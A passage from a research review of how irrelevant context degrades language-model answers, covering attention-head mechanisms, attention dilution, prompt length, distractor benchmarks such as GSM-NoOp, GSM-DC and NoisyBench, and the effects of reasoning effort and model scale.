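Niu and colleagues concluded that each kind of fact has its own entrainment heads, although they saw some overlap. Later work suggests that the mechanism is mostly shared. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) searched the same model for the 80 most useful heads, once for each of 19 kinds of relation and once for a mixture of all 19. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set.

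Adding a distractor to the prompt reduced the correct answer's lead over the distractor. Zheng and Shi switched off attention heads and measured how much of the lost lead returned. Switching off the mixed set restored 146% on average, and switching off heads chosen for the specific relation restored 140%. Both figures are above 100%, which means the correct answer ended up further ahead than it had been with no distractor.

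Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that models also copy whole sentences, and that 2% to 4% of attention heads control this copying. Most of these heads are the same across different relations, so anyone looking for an early signal could follow one set through training instead of finding a new set for each kind of question.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets three conditions for concluding that a head causes an effect. Switching the head off must leave other heads unchanged, the measure must not already be at its floor or ceiling, and the effect must exceed that of comparable heads on fresh data. Zheng and Shi's experiment largely meets these conditions. They measured differences in logits, and switching off random heads from the same layers had almost no effect or made things worse.

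The causal evidence for copying is therefore strong, at least in models of up to nine billion parameters that complete simple facts. It is less clear whether suppressing copying is safe in practice, since a model also has to copy from its context when it answers from a document. Zheng and Shi found that suppression did little damage on simple tasks that depend on examples in the prompt, but they left tests with retrieved documents and long contexts to future work.

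### Competition for attention

An attention head converts scores into weights using the same softmax formula that converts logits into probabilities. Suppose that one relevant token scores 5 and each of *n* irrelevant tokens scores 0. The relevant token's weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + *n*)

If the relevant token has an attention score of 5 and each irrelevant token has a score of 0, the relevant token's weight with 100 irrelevant tokens is 148/248, or 60%, since e⁵ is about 148. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, its weight is 148/10,148, or about 1.5%. To get back to 60%, its score would have to rise by ln(100), about 4.6, to 9.6. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that, in general, a token's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* when scores are fixed, where *n* is the number of tokens. To keep its weight, the token's lead over the other scores must grow with the logarithm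 of *n*.

This is a simplified picture of a single head. In practice, irrelevant tokens' scores vary, so a longer text is more likely to include one that scores as high as the relevant token. A model also has many heads, and only a few of them may need to find the right passage.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified heads that do this. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the sentence could answer. They counted a hit for a head whenever the model was writing a word from the hidden sentence and the head gave that same word in the text its highest weight. Only about 3% to 6% of heads had hits for at least a tenth of the words. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every tested model's score below 50 out of 100, while switching off 50 random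 heads lowered scores much less.

These retrieval heads matter more when a model writes out its reasoning. In a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, switching them off considerably reduced accuracy with chain-of-thought but barely changed it when the model answered directly. Wu and colleagues found that without these heads the model missed important details in the question as it reasoned.

The switching experiments show that models need retrieval heads to find information. The explanation of why an intact model sometimes fails is weaker because it rests on attention maps. In some failures, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. In others, they attended mostly to the first token, an attention sink, and the model made up an answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) also points out that the scoring method can miss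 heads that find a passage by its meaning and don't copy its words.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested dilution more directly. The researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents and name the one that best answers a query. On web search queries, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. They also measured the share of one layer's attention output that came from the right document, counting the content each token contributes as well as its attention weight. This share fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of the whole output fell by only about a third, so material from irrelevant documents had replaced almost everything from the right one.

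They then tried two remedies. The first multiplies every attention score by *s* ln(*N*), where *N* is the number of documents and *s* is a constant. If the right document scores Δ above the others, its weight becomes roughly

1 / (1 + *N*^(1 − *s*Δ))

which no longer shrinks towards zero as long as *s*Δ is at least 1. This raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The second remedy let the later layers attend only to the 256 most promising documents, and raised accuracy to 18.8%.

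These interventions are good evidence that competition for attention causes some of the failures, but that competition doesn't explain the whole fall from 95.8%. A conventional search system trained on the same data also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. Discarding all but 256 documents removes some of these similar documents as well as reducing competition for attention. Rescaling the scores tests the effect of competition more cleanly because every document stays in the prompt. After rescaling, the right document still received only 1.9% of the layer's attention, up from 0.18%, so a small share can be enough.

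### Length by itself

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether long prompts worsen a model's performance even when it can find everything it needs. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. The problems included school maths, multiple-choice knowledge questions, programming tasks and adding three numbers from a list of 50.

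A separate check tested whether the model could recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2 percentage points lower than with the short prompts. On the addition task, about 7,000 tokens cut accuracy from 96% to 37%, while exact recitation fell by only 8 percentage points.

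Being able to recite a problem doesn't mean the model was undistracted while solving it, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task with 30,000 spaces, and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 30 on school maths. They then masked the filler completely, so that no token could attend to it:

| Task | Llama: no filler | Llama: 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral: no filler | Mistral: 30,000 masked tokens |
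|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The filler contributes nothing to any attention head, so neither copying nor competition for attention can explain these losses. But it still separates the evidence from the question. Both models encode the distance between tokens, and the parts of a short problem are usually much closer together than 30,000 tokens. Du and colleagues relate their results to earlier work that attributes similar problems to uneven exposure to different positions during training.

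Another experiment separated length from distance by putting the spaces first and keeping the evidence next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. But the model could attend to the spaces in this test, so competition for attention could explain the drop. Each experiment therefore rules out only one of the two alternative explanations, distance and competition for attention.

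A test that put masked filler before an adjacent evidence and question would remove both attention to the filler and the added distance between the evidence and question. Performance would probably drop little or not at all, because these models' attention depends on relative distance, and the distances within the problem would be the same as in the short prompt. "Length alone" is therefore a slightly misleading description. The masked experiment is strong causal evidence that distance has an effect, and the other experiment shows that harm remains when the distance stays short.

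The effect was smaller in the commercial models of the time. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and none on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths.

When school maths problems were padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7% if it first recited the relevant evidence and then solved the problem in a fresh, shorter prompt. The fresh prompt removed both the essays' distracting content and their length, so the result doesn't show which of the two had lowered accuracy.

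### How much copying explains

Copying best explains a changed answer when the irrelevant text contains a plausible wrong answer. It doesn't easily explain Zhang and colleagues' finding that pseudo-words, which share almost nothing with the question or its possible answers, still flip some answers. Suppose the choice is between options B and C, and neither letter appears in the added text. Copying raises the logits of fragments of the pseudo-words, which lowers the probabilities of B and C by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. If the answer flips, something else must have changed the difference between their logits.

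Niu and colleagues' results also suggest that irrelevant context does more than make its own words more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, putting one random word before the question lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.2 on average. An increase in the random word's own logit cannot cause that drop.

Competition for attention and prompt length don't fully explain the effect of irrelevant context either, because as few as 10 tokens of pseudo-words have an effect. In the softmax example, going from 100 irrelevant tokens to 110 lowers the relevant token's weight only from 60% to 57%. Ten tokens also barely lengthen the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues put them before the question, so they don't separate its parts.

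More likely, the added text slightly changes how the model processes every later word, which is enough to change the answer when two options are almost equally probable. The patching experiments in *The Intrusion Pathway* fit this account, since most of the effect did not come from heads attending directly to the irrelevant text. However, those experiments used small models and simple factual prompts, and Zhang and colleagues leave open what causes the flips in current models.

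## How much do irrelevant details hurt current models?

Unrelated text has little effect on the average accuracy of the strongest models tested in mid-2026, although it still changes their answers to individual questions. Text that resembles the task lowers scores more. In one study from January 2026, such text cut leading models' scores on a bias test by more than a third, though some of it was arguably relevant. The studies disagree mostly because they add different things to the prompt, use different tasks and score the results differently.

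### The early maths tests

Shi and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence only into problems that at least one prompting method could already solve. They varied whether the sentence was on topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the problem's numbers. One off-topic template gave a person's shoe size. OpenAI's Codex model, writing out its reasoning, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of altered ones. Its accuracy was 63.1% with on-topic sentences and 80.7% with off-topic ones. The size of the number made little difference.

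Codex answered correctly with every sampled distractor sentence for only 6% of the original problems. But when it attempted each altered problem 20 times, it solved 99.7% of them at least once. The distractors therefore rarely made a problem impossible for the model, but they made a correct answer less likely. Taking the most common of the 20 answers raised accuracy to 88.1%, and telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised it to 77.8%.

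The drops were larger on GSM-NoOp, the part of *GSM-Symbolic* that contains the kiwi problem, where the inserted remarks look more like steps in the calculation than a shoe size does. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model lost more than 65%, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight worked solutions to the same problem in the prompt, with different numbers and without the irrelevant remark. These should have made the necessary steps obvious, but most models did no better.

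*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o current in 2024. When the test included all of the paper's model-written clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. When it included only the 117 clauses that passed GPT-5.5's audit, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

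The post presents this partly as progress since 2024, but the old GPT-4o also stopped failing once the doubtful clauses were removed, so the choice of clauses explains the change better than model improvements do. The audited test is also small. A two-point drop amounts to two or three questions, and the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

A separate reanalysis weakens another claim in the original paper, that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers in a problem change. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 20 models. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop in several of those models. This is another reason not to treat the 2024 results as a measure of how well models reason, though it doesn't directly concern irrelevant remarks.

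### Controlling the number of distractors

GSM-DC, a benchmark from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoids most arguments about relevance by generating each problem from a graph of quantities, as iGSM does. In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, which makes 4. The Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, which makes 16. (The benchmark keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5, so it records the answer as 1.)

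The program then adds quantities that the answer doesn't depend on. For example, the number of seafood supermarkets is the sum of the other three quantities. It is a tempting distractor because it depends on everything in the solution.

Yang and colleagues scored each solution in three ways. Path accuracy requires the solution to use every necessary dependency and no irrelevant quantities. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number.

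Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems of two to five steps, with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy stayed higher than step accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the solution format the models learned from examples in the prompt, but there are only five possible answers, so guessing would also be right about a fifth of the time.

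Distractors did more harm in longer problems. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ measures sensitivity to them. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The increase is plausible, but the formula doesn't fit the reported step scores. With an exponent of 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 3.8. Grok's error rate on five-step problems started at 57%, so the formula would put it above 100%. The reported rate rose to 81%.

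### Training on distractors

Yang and colleagues also trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 of these problems. The training problems had up to 15 steps, and the copies differed in how many distractors they saw. The table gives each copy's step accuracy.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, without |
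|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% | 17.1% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| A moderate number | 65.8% | 69.4% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| A mixture | 73.2% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

Training with many distractors removed most of the harm on problems of familiar length without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training with only a few also reduced the harm but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points.

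The copy trained without distractors must have followed the right path in at least 82% of clean problems, because a solution can't pass on steps without also passing on path. With distractors, this fell to 41.3%, and arithmetic errors in some of those solutions brought step accuracy down to 35.9%. So 13% of its solutions with the right path had arithmetic errors, compared with only about 2% for the copy trained on a mixture. Most of the loss came from using the wrong quantities, but distractors also seem to have disrupted calculations that the model had set up correctly.

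The copy trained without distractors and the copy trained with many were equally accurate on clean problems of familiar length, but their accuracy differed by 42 points once distractors were present. Measuring reliance on irrelevant context therefore adds information that accuracy on clean problems misses. However, reliance predicted performance on harder problems poorly. The copy trained without distractors was by far the most distractible of the five, yet it came second on long clean problems. These results come from a single small model, trained and tested on the same sentence templates, but they show that developers can change reliance a great deal without changing capability much.

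Searching at test time helped a little on long problems. Yang and colleagues trained a second model to score partial solutions and used the scores to choose which ones to continue. This raised step accuracy on long problems with distractors from 18.6% to 24.2% for the copy trained with many distractors.

### Collapses on NoisyBench

In January 2026, *Lost in the Noise* reported much larger failures on a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing tests of reasoning, answering from documents, using tools and alignment. Each question comes in four versions: with nothing added, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with a "hard negative". A hard negative is a passage on the same topic that looks useful but isn't supposed to help answer the question. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote these passages for most of the tests, but those for the document tests came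 from the tests themselves.

The most striking drops were on BBQ, a test of social bias, where Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1-0528's from 93.0% to 33.7%. In one BBQ question, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they ended up in their jobs, and the model must say who did very well in high school. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

The paper's discussion attributes these falls to random distractors, but its results table lists both figures under hard negatives. The two models still scored 90.0% and 87.0% with random documents, and 84.0% and 85.0% with random chats. Completely unrelated text therefore lowered scores somewhat on this test but didn't cause the collapse.

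Some of the hard negatives were probably relevant, too. One BBQ question introduces two parents, Noor and Miguel, and asks who strictly obeys their husband. A model that got it wrong cited a passage in the added text in which Noor listened to her husband and accepted his view. That passage is weak evidence for a stereotyped answer, but it is about Noor herself, and the original question gives no such evidence. An automated check meant to reject passages that changed or gave away the answer removed only 2.7% of the samples, whereas GPT-5.5 rejected 88% of the clauses in the kiwi replication. The materials are different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the objection to GSM-NoOp probably applies to some of NoisyBench.

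The scoring can make the harm look smaller or larger. Most tests count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, with eight attempts unless the original test sets another number. If a model's chance of solving a question falls from 90% to 50%, it will still succeed at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. This rule hides moderate harm, so the falls on BBQ are, if anything, understated. The tool-use tests require every attempt to succeed. With four attempts, the same fall from 90% to 50% would lower the score from 66% to 6%.

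The overall averages in *Lost in the Noise* exaggerate the harm because the paper combines the eleven scores using a harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. The largest reported fall is 80.6%, for a small DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters. With an ordinary average, the fall would be about 45%. Much of the difference comes from one tool-use test, on which the model's score dropped from 10.2% to 0.8%.

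### Stable averages and unstable answers

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect on average accuracy. They put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before questions from four tests: MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The eight models they tested used no written reasoning before answering, or as little as their settings allowed. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test.

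Results on individual questions were less stable. The table shows the results on GPQA, which include the highest INS and WTD in the study. INS is the average size of the change on each question, and WTD is the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

| Model | Accuracy with nothing added | Change in average (points) | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
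| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6% | 22.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6% | 21.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the highest INS, 13.6%, but much of that instability was improvement, since its accuracy rose by 8.5 points when meaningless text was added. Mistral-Large-3 has the highest WTD. Its average accuracy fell by only 3 points, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 53 points on the 19 worst-affected questions. The INS for gpt-oss-120b is too low to be accurate, because the true value can't be smaller than the change in average accuracy. The correction for sampling noise must have removed too much.

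Not every model's average was stable, either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, where its INS was 6.9%, so most of the changes must have been losses rather than gains.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify the errors behind GPT-5.4's largest changes. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared with the added text were calculation errors. In one case, GPT-5.4 correctly reduced 22 / 2 + 9 to 11 + 9, then answered 19. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors were wrong facts, such as naming Napoli instead of Liverpool as the runner-up in a football group. Unlike the errors in the kiwi problem, none of these used anything from the pseudo-words.

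### Why the two studies differ

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appears in both studies and offers the most direct comparison. On GPQA, it lost 2.1 points with pseudo-words in the study by Zhang and colleagues and 2.9 points with random documents in *Lost in the Noise*. The studies used different scoring rules and amounts of reasoning, so the match is partly luck, but there is no sign of a contradiction when the model, the test and the kind of context are similar. The results from *Lost in the Noise* diverge once the context or the task changes:

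| Test | Nothing added | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 78.2% | 75.3% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 93.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| MuSiQue (combining facts from documents) | 85.0% | 74.0% | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| TauBench retail (customer service with tools) | 67.8% | 56.9% | 32.2% | 25.4% |

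The task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of context. Hard negatives lower gpt-oss-120b's score by 3 points on competition maths but by 42 on customer service. A maths problem is self-contained, so a passage about similar concepts doesn't change the question. In a customer-service task, the model must take in a customer's wishes and the shop's records over many steps, so a plausible extra detail can change what it does. The strict scoring of tool use then makes the drop larger.

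Newer models are not always less affected by irrelevant details, at least in average accuracy. GPT-4.1 is much older than GPT-5.5, but its average also moved by at most 0.9 points on all four of Zhang and colleagues' tests, while the average of GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-4.1, moved by up to 2.1. The clearest advantage of GPT-5.5 is on individual questions, where its WTD on GPQA was about half that of GPT-4.1. Results for the same model also vary widely between studies. GPT-4.1's step accuracy fell to 2% on GSM-DC, despite the small changes in its average accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' tests.

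It is harder to tell how much hard negatives hurt the newest models. Zhang and colleagues didn't test them, and *Lost in the Noise* tested models from 2025. The small audited drops for Claude Opus 4.6 in the kiwi replication are encouraging, but grade-school maths is easy for that model, and the irrelevant text was a single clause, much shorter than NoisyBench's passages, most of which exceed 12,000 tokens.

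A model's score without distractors poorly predicts its score with them. On MultihopRAG, another test of combining facts from documents, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini-2.5-Flash both scored 77% without distractors. With hard negatives, gpt-oss-120b scored 72.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 31.0%. But on SealQA, which uses web searches, hard negatives lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 23 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's by only 5. A single reliance score would have been misleading for at least one of these tests.

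### Kinds and lengths of context

Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of irrelevant context on GPT-5.4: pseudo-words, random real tokens, random web pages, and earlier conversation in which the model answered other questions from the same test. All four made answers unstable. The earlier questions and answers produced the highest INS on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, probably because their format was closest to the task. Similarly, random chats hurt gpt-oss-120b more than random documents did on every test in the table above except BBQ.

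No single kind of text was worst on every measure. Pseudo-words produced the highest WTD of the four on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA. The different kinds affected the same questions to some extent, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Sampling noise lowers these figures. In a smaller open model, where Zhang and colleagues could read the probabilities directly, the average correlation was 0.70.

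For GPT-5.4, WTD on MMLU-Pro kept rising as the pseudo-words grew from 10 tokens to 10,000, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100 tokens. In both models, the affected questions changed with length. For GPT-5.5, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.54 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.24 with those caused by 10,000. A short test may therefore estimate GPT-5.5's overall instability fairly well but miss many of the questions that the model would get wrong with a long document.

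*Lost in the Noise* found that mixing random documents, random chats and hard negatives lowered scores more than any one kind of distractor alone. The paper kept the total length constant, so the extra harm must have come from the content.

*Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, used an automated tree search to generate distracting text that strongly reduced models' performance. Tests that search for harmful text in this way estimate the worst-case effect of irrelevant context, while tests with random web pages estimate its typical effect. A model could improve on one kind of test without improving on the other.

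Irrelevant details may hurt agents more than models that answer a single question. *Lost in the Noise* gave models tools such as document search and a calculator, and let them plan over several steps. These agents scored higher than the same models without tools when no distractors were added, but lower with every kind of distractor. The paper suggests that agents rely too heavily on retrieved text and carry early mistakes into later steps. It also describes agents calling the search tool repeatedly, which adds more irrelevant text.

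Training helped less reliably on NoisyBench than on GSM-DC. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B's overall score fell from 24.6 to 16.7 after supervised training on examples with distractors. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised it to 31.5, and an extra reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues tested their model on the same kind of problem it had trained on, while NoisyBench covers tasks quite unlike the training data.

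### Does more reasoning help?

A small amount of reasoning greatly reduces the harm from unrelated text. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 had a WTD of 26.2% on MMLU-Pro, and GPT-5.5 had 10.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that switching GPT-5.4 to low reasoning effort, which used about 130 reasoning tokens per question, sharply reduced both its INS and its WTD and largely closed the gap between the two models. Raising the effort further brought no steady improvement, and going from medium to high didn't lower WTD for either model.

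Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step had a similar effect. On MMLU-Pro, its INS fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its WTD from 19.7% to 6.4%. On SimpleQA, its WTD fell less, from 11.8% to 7.6%. Working through a problem can help a model avoid arithmetic errors, but it helps less with recalling facts. Consistent with this, calculation errors had largely disappeared from GPT-5.4's answers at high effort. In most of the remaining errors, it answered a slightly different question or applied the wrong rule.

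Some of the improvement may reflect higher accuracy, which can lower INS without making a model better at ignoring irrelevant text. Low reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score on MMLU-Pro from 81.2% to 87.9% with no irrelevant text added.

*Lost in the Noise* reports the opposite trend. Using a method from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025), the researchers generated five answers to each question, sorted them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the five positions. With nothing added, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer on BBQ and a set of hard logic puzzles, but rose on MuSiQue and the customer-service test. With hard negatives added, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer on every test and for every model.

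Sorting the answers within each question controls for difficulty, since hard questions would otherwise produce both longer reasoning and more errors. But it can't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a model may write more because a distractor has already confused it. Zhang and colleagues changed only the effort setting, which gives better evidence about cause. The two findings are compatible, because a higher setting can make a model more stable on average even if the longest runs at any given setting are the most likely to be wrong. The two studies also used different distractors, and text that looks relevant gives a model more to reason about than pseudo-words do.

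Other results in *Lost in the Noise* support this reading. Distractors that were more similar to the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output and, if anything, shortened it slightly.

Irrelevant text can also shorten models' reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev found this effect with long irrelevant context, along with lower performance, in *Reasoning Shift* (2026). In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the effect varied by model. At high effort on MMLU-Pro, adding 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words cut gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning by 20%, from 2,041 tokens to 1,631, while GPT-5.4's grew by 10% and GPT-5.5's barely changed. Even so, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Reasoning length alone is therefore a poor measure of distraction, because irrelevant text can lengthen or shorten reasoning,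 and a large change in length can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

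## Does the influence of irrelevant context shrink as models grow and train longer?

Larger models are better at resisting irrelevant text that suggests a plausible wrong answer, but some kinds of unrelated text shift their logits more than those of smaller models. Longer training doesn't reliably reduce the influence of irrelevant text either. During OLMo-3's training, answers became less stable as accuracy rose, and even less stable when the developers turned the model into an assistant.

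### Copying in larger models

The clearest evidence on size concerns contextual entrainment, the boost a token's logit gets just from appearing in the context. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues measured it in seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and checked the results on six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion. For each of their four kinds of context, they fitted a power law:

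*E* = *a* · *N*^*b*

Here *E* is the distractor's average boost, *N* is the number of parameters, and *a* and *b* are constants. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the boost by 10^*b*, so the boost grows with size if *b* is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

| Context | Boost at 111 million | Boost at 13 billion | *b* (95% interval) | Effect of a tenfold increase in size | *b* in Pythia |
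|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the question | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 (−0.44 to −0.22) | ×0.47 | −0.258 |
| Related true statement | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 (−0.16 to −0.11) | ×0.73 | −0.089 |
| Irrelevant true statement | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 (+0.05 to +0.13) | ×1.23 | +0.078 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 (+0.14 to +0.30) | ×1.65 | +0.156 |

The trend goes in the same direction in both model families. Cerebras-GPT's larger models also trained on more text, but all the Pythia models trained on the same amount, so extra training data can't explain the trend in Pythia.

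Kukreja and colleagues suggest that as models grow, they get better both at reproducing patterns from their context and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they know. A false claim about Germany's capital conflicts with what the model knows, but the word "Calculator" doesn't, so it gives the model nothing to reject. Their explanation fits the results, but they didn't look inside the models to test it.

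The boost shrinks most steeply with model size for false statements, which aren't task-irrelevant because they bear on the answer. It also shrinks for one of the other three kinds of context, but grows for the remaining two.

### Do the larger shifts matter?

Logits tend to spread out as models grow, so a larger boost doesn't necessarily make a model more distractible. With no added context, the correct answer's logit in Cerebras-GPT grew with an exponent of about +0.13, or ×1.35 for a tenfold increase in size, which is faster than the boost from irrelevant statements grew. Kukreja and colleagues cite this exponent as evidence that their four sets of questions were equally hard, but it also suggests that the same relative disturbance would produce a larger shift in a larger model.

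The correct answer's lead over the distractor is a better guide to the risk of a wrong answer. The table gives the average lead in logits for the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models. A negative number means the distractor was ahead.

| Context | 111 million, nothing added | 111 million, with context | 13 billion, nothing added | 13 billion, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the question | 0.97 | −5.53 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
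| Related true statement | 1.62 | −4.09 | 4.93 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant true statement | 6.30 | 3.33 | 10.40 | 5.96 |
| Random word | 6.27 | 5.54 | 10.42 | 8.24 |

A random word reduced the correct answer's lead over that word by 0.73 in the smallest model and 2.18 in the largest, so Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring such words. But the largest model still had the bigger lead afterwards. Its average lead corresponds to odds of about 3,800 to 1 in favor of the correct answer over the random word, compared with about 250 to 1 in the smallest model.

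In Cerebras-GPT, the loss from a random word rose from 12% to 21% of the original lead, while the loss from an irrelevant statement fell slightly, from 47% to 43%. In Pythia, both shares barely changed between the smallest and largest models, going from 17% to 19% for random words and from 21% to 20% for irrelevant statements. On this measure, model size makes little difference to the effect of unrelated text, except for random words in Cerebras-GPT. Size makes a large difference for related statements, which put the distractor well ahead in the smallest model but hardly reduced the correct answer's lead in the largest.

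These are averages, so the lead may be small on some questions even when the average lead is large. Kukreja and colleagues report logits rather than how often the top answer changed, so their results don't show whether larger models made more or fewer mistakes.

### Newer models and whole sentences

Cerebras-GPT and Pythia date from 2023, were not post-trained as assistants, and were tested with only a word or a sentence of added context. Liu and Chu tested 20 models from four families (Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3), ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the boost to a whole sentence as the change in its average log-probability per token. In one test, they put an opinion about immigrant neighbours before a question about the importance of family and measured how much more likely the model became to repeat the opinion.

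This boost fell with size in all four families. In Qwen3, it fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion, or about 9% for each tenfold increase in size. This trend is much weaker than most in Cerebras-GPT. The boost for false statements about the question rose slightly with size, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found that it fell steeply.

The different measures may account for much of this disagreement. A sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France" contains only one false word, so a larger model could become less likely to repeat "France" but more likely to repeat the rest of the sentence. Log-probabilities also can't exceed zero, so if a larger model already assigns a fairly high probability to a fluent sentence without the context, adding the context can't raise its log-probability as far.

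Liu and Chu also measured how the context changed the probability of sentences that did not appear in it. These effects grew with model size. For a sentence that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question, the boost rose from about 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models of each family to about 0.8–1.0 in the largest. They call this distraction, but the context can also raise the probability of right answers. In Qwen3, the boost to a statement that answered the question rose with model size from 0.06 to 0.27.

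They interpret this as a shift in the kind of influence context has, with small models mostly repeating its words and large ones also picking up its topic and style. If so, a measure based only on copying could show the influence of irrelevant text shrinking when part of it had shifted to topic and style.

An irrelevant-context share could in principle cover both forms of influence, but no published study appears to have compared these shares across model sizes. The closest measure is the fraction of its lead that the correct answer loses, but this covers only two tokens and leaves out the question's influence.

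### Inverse scaling and its reversals

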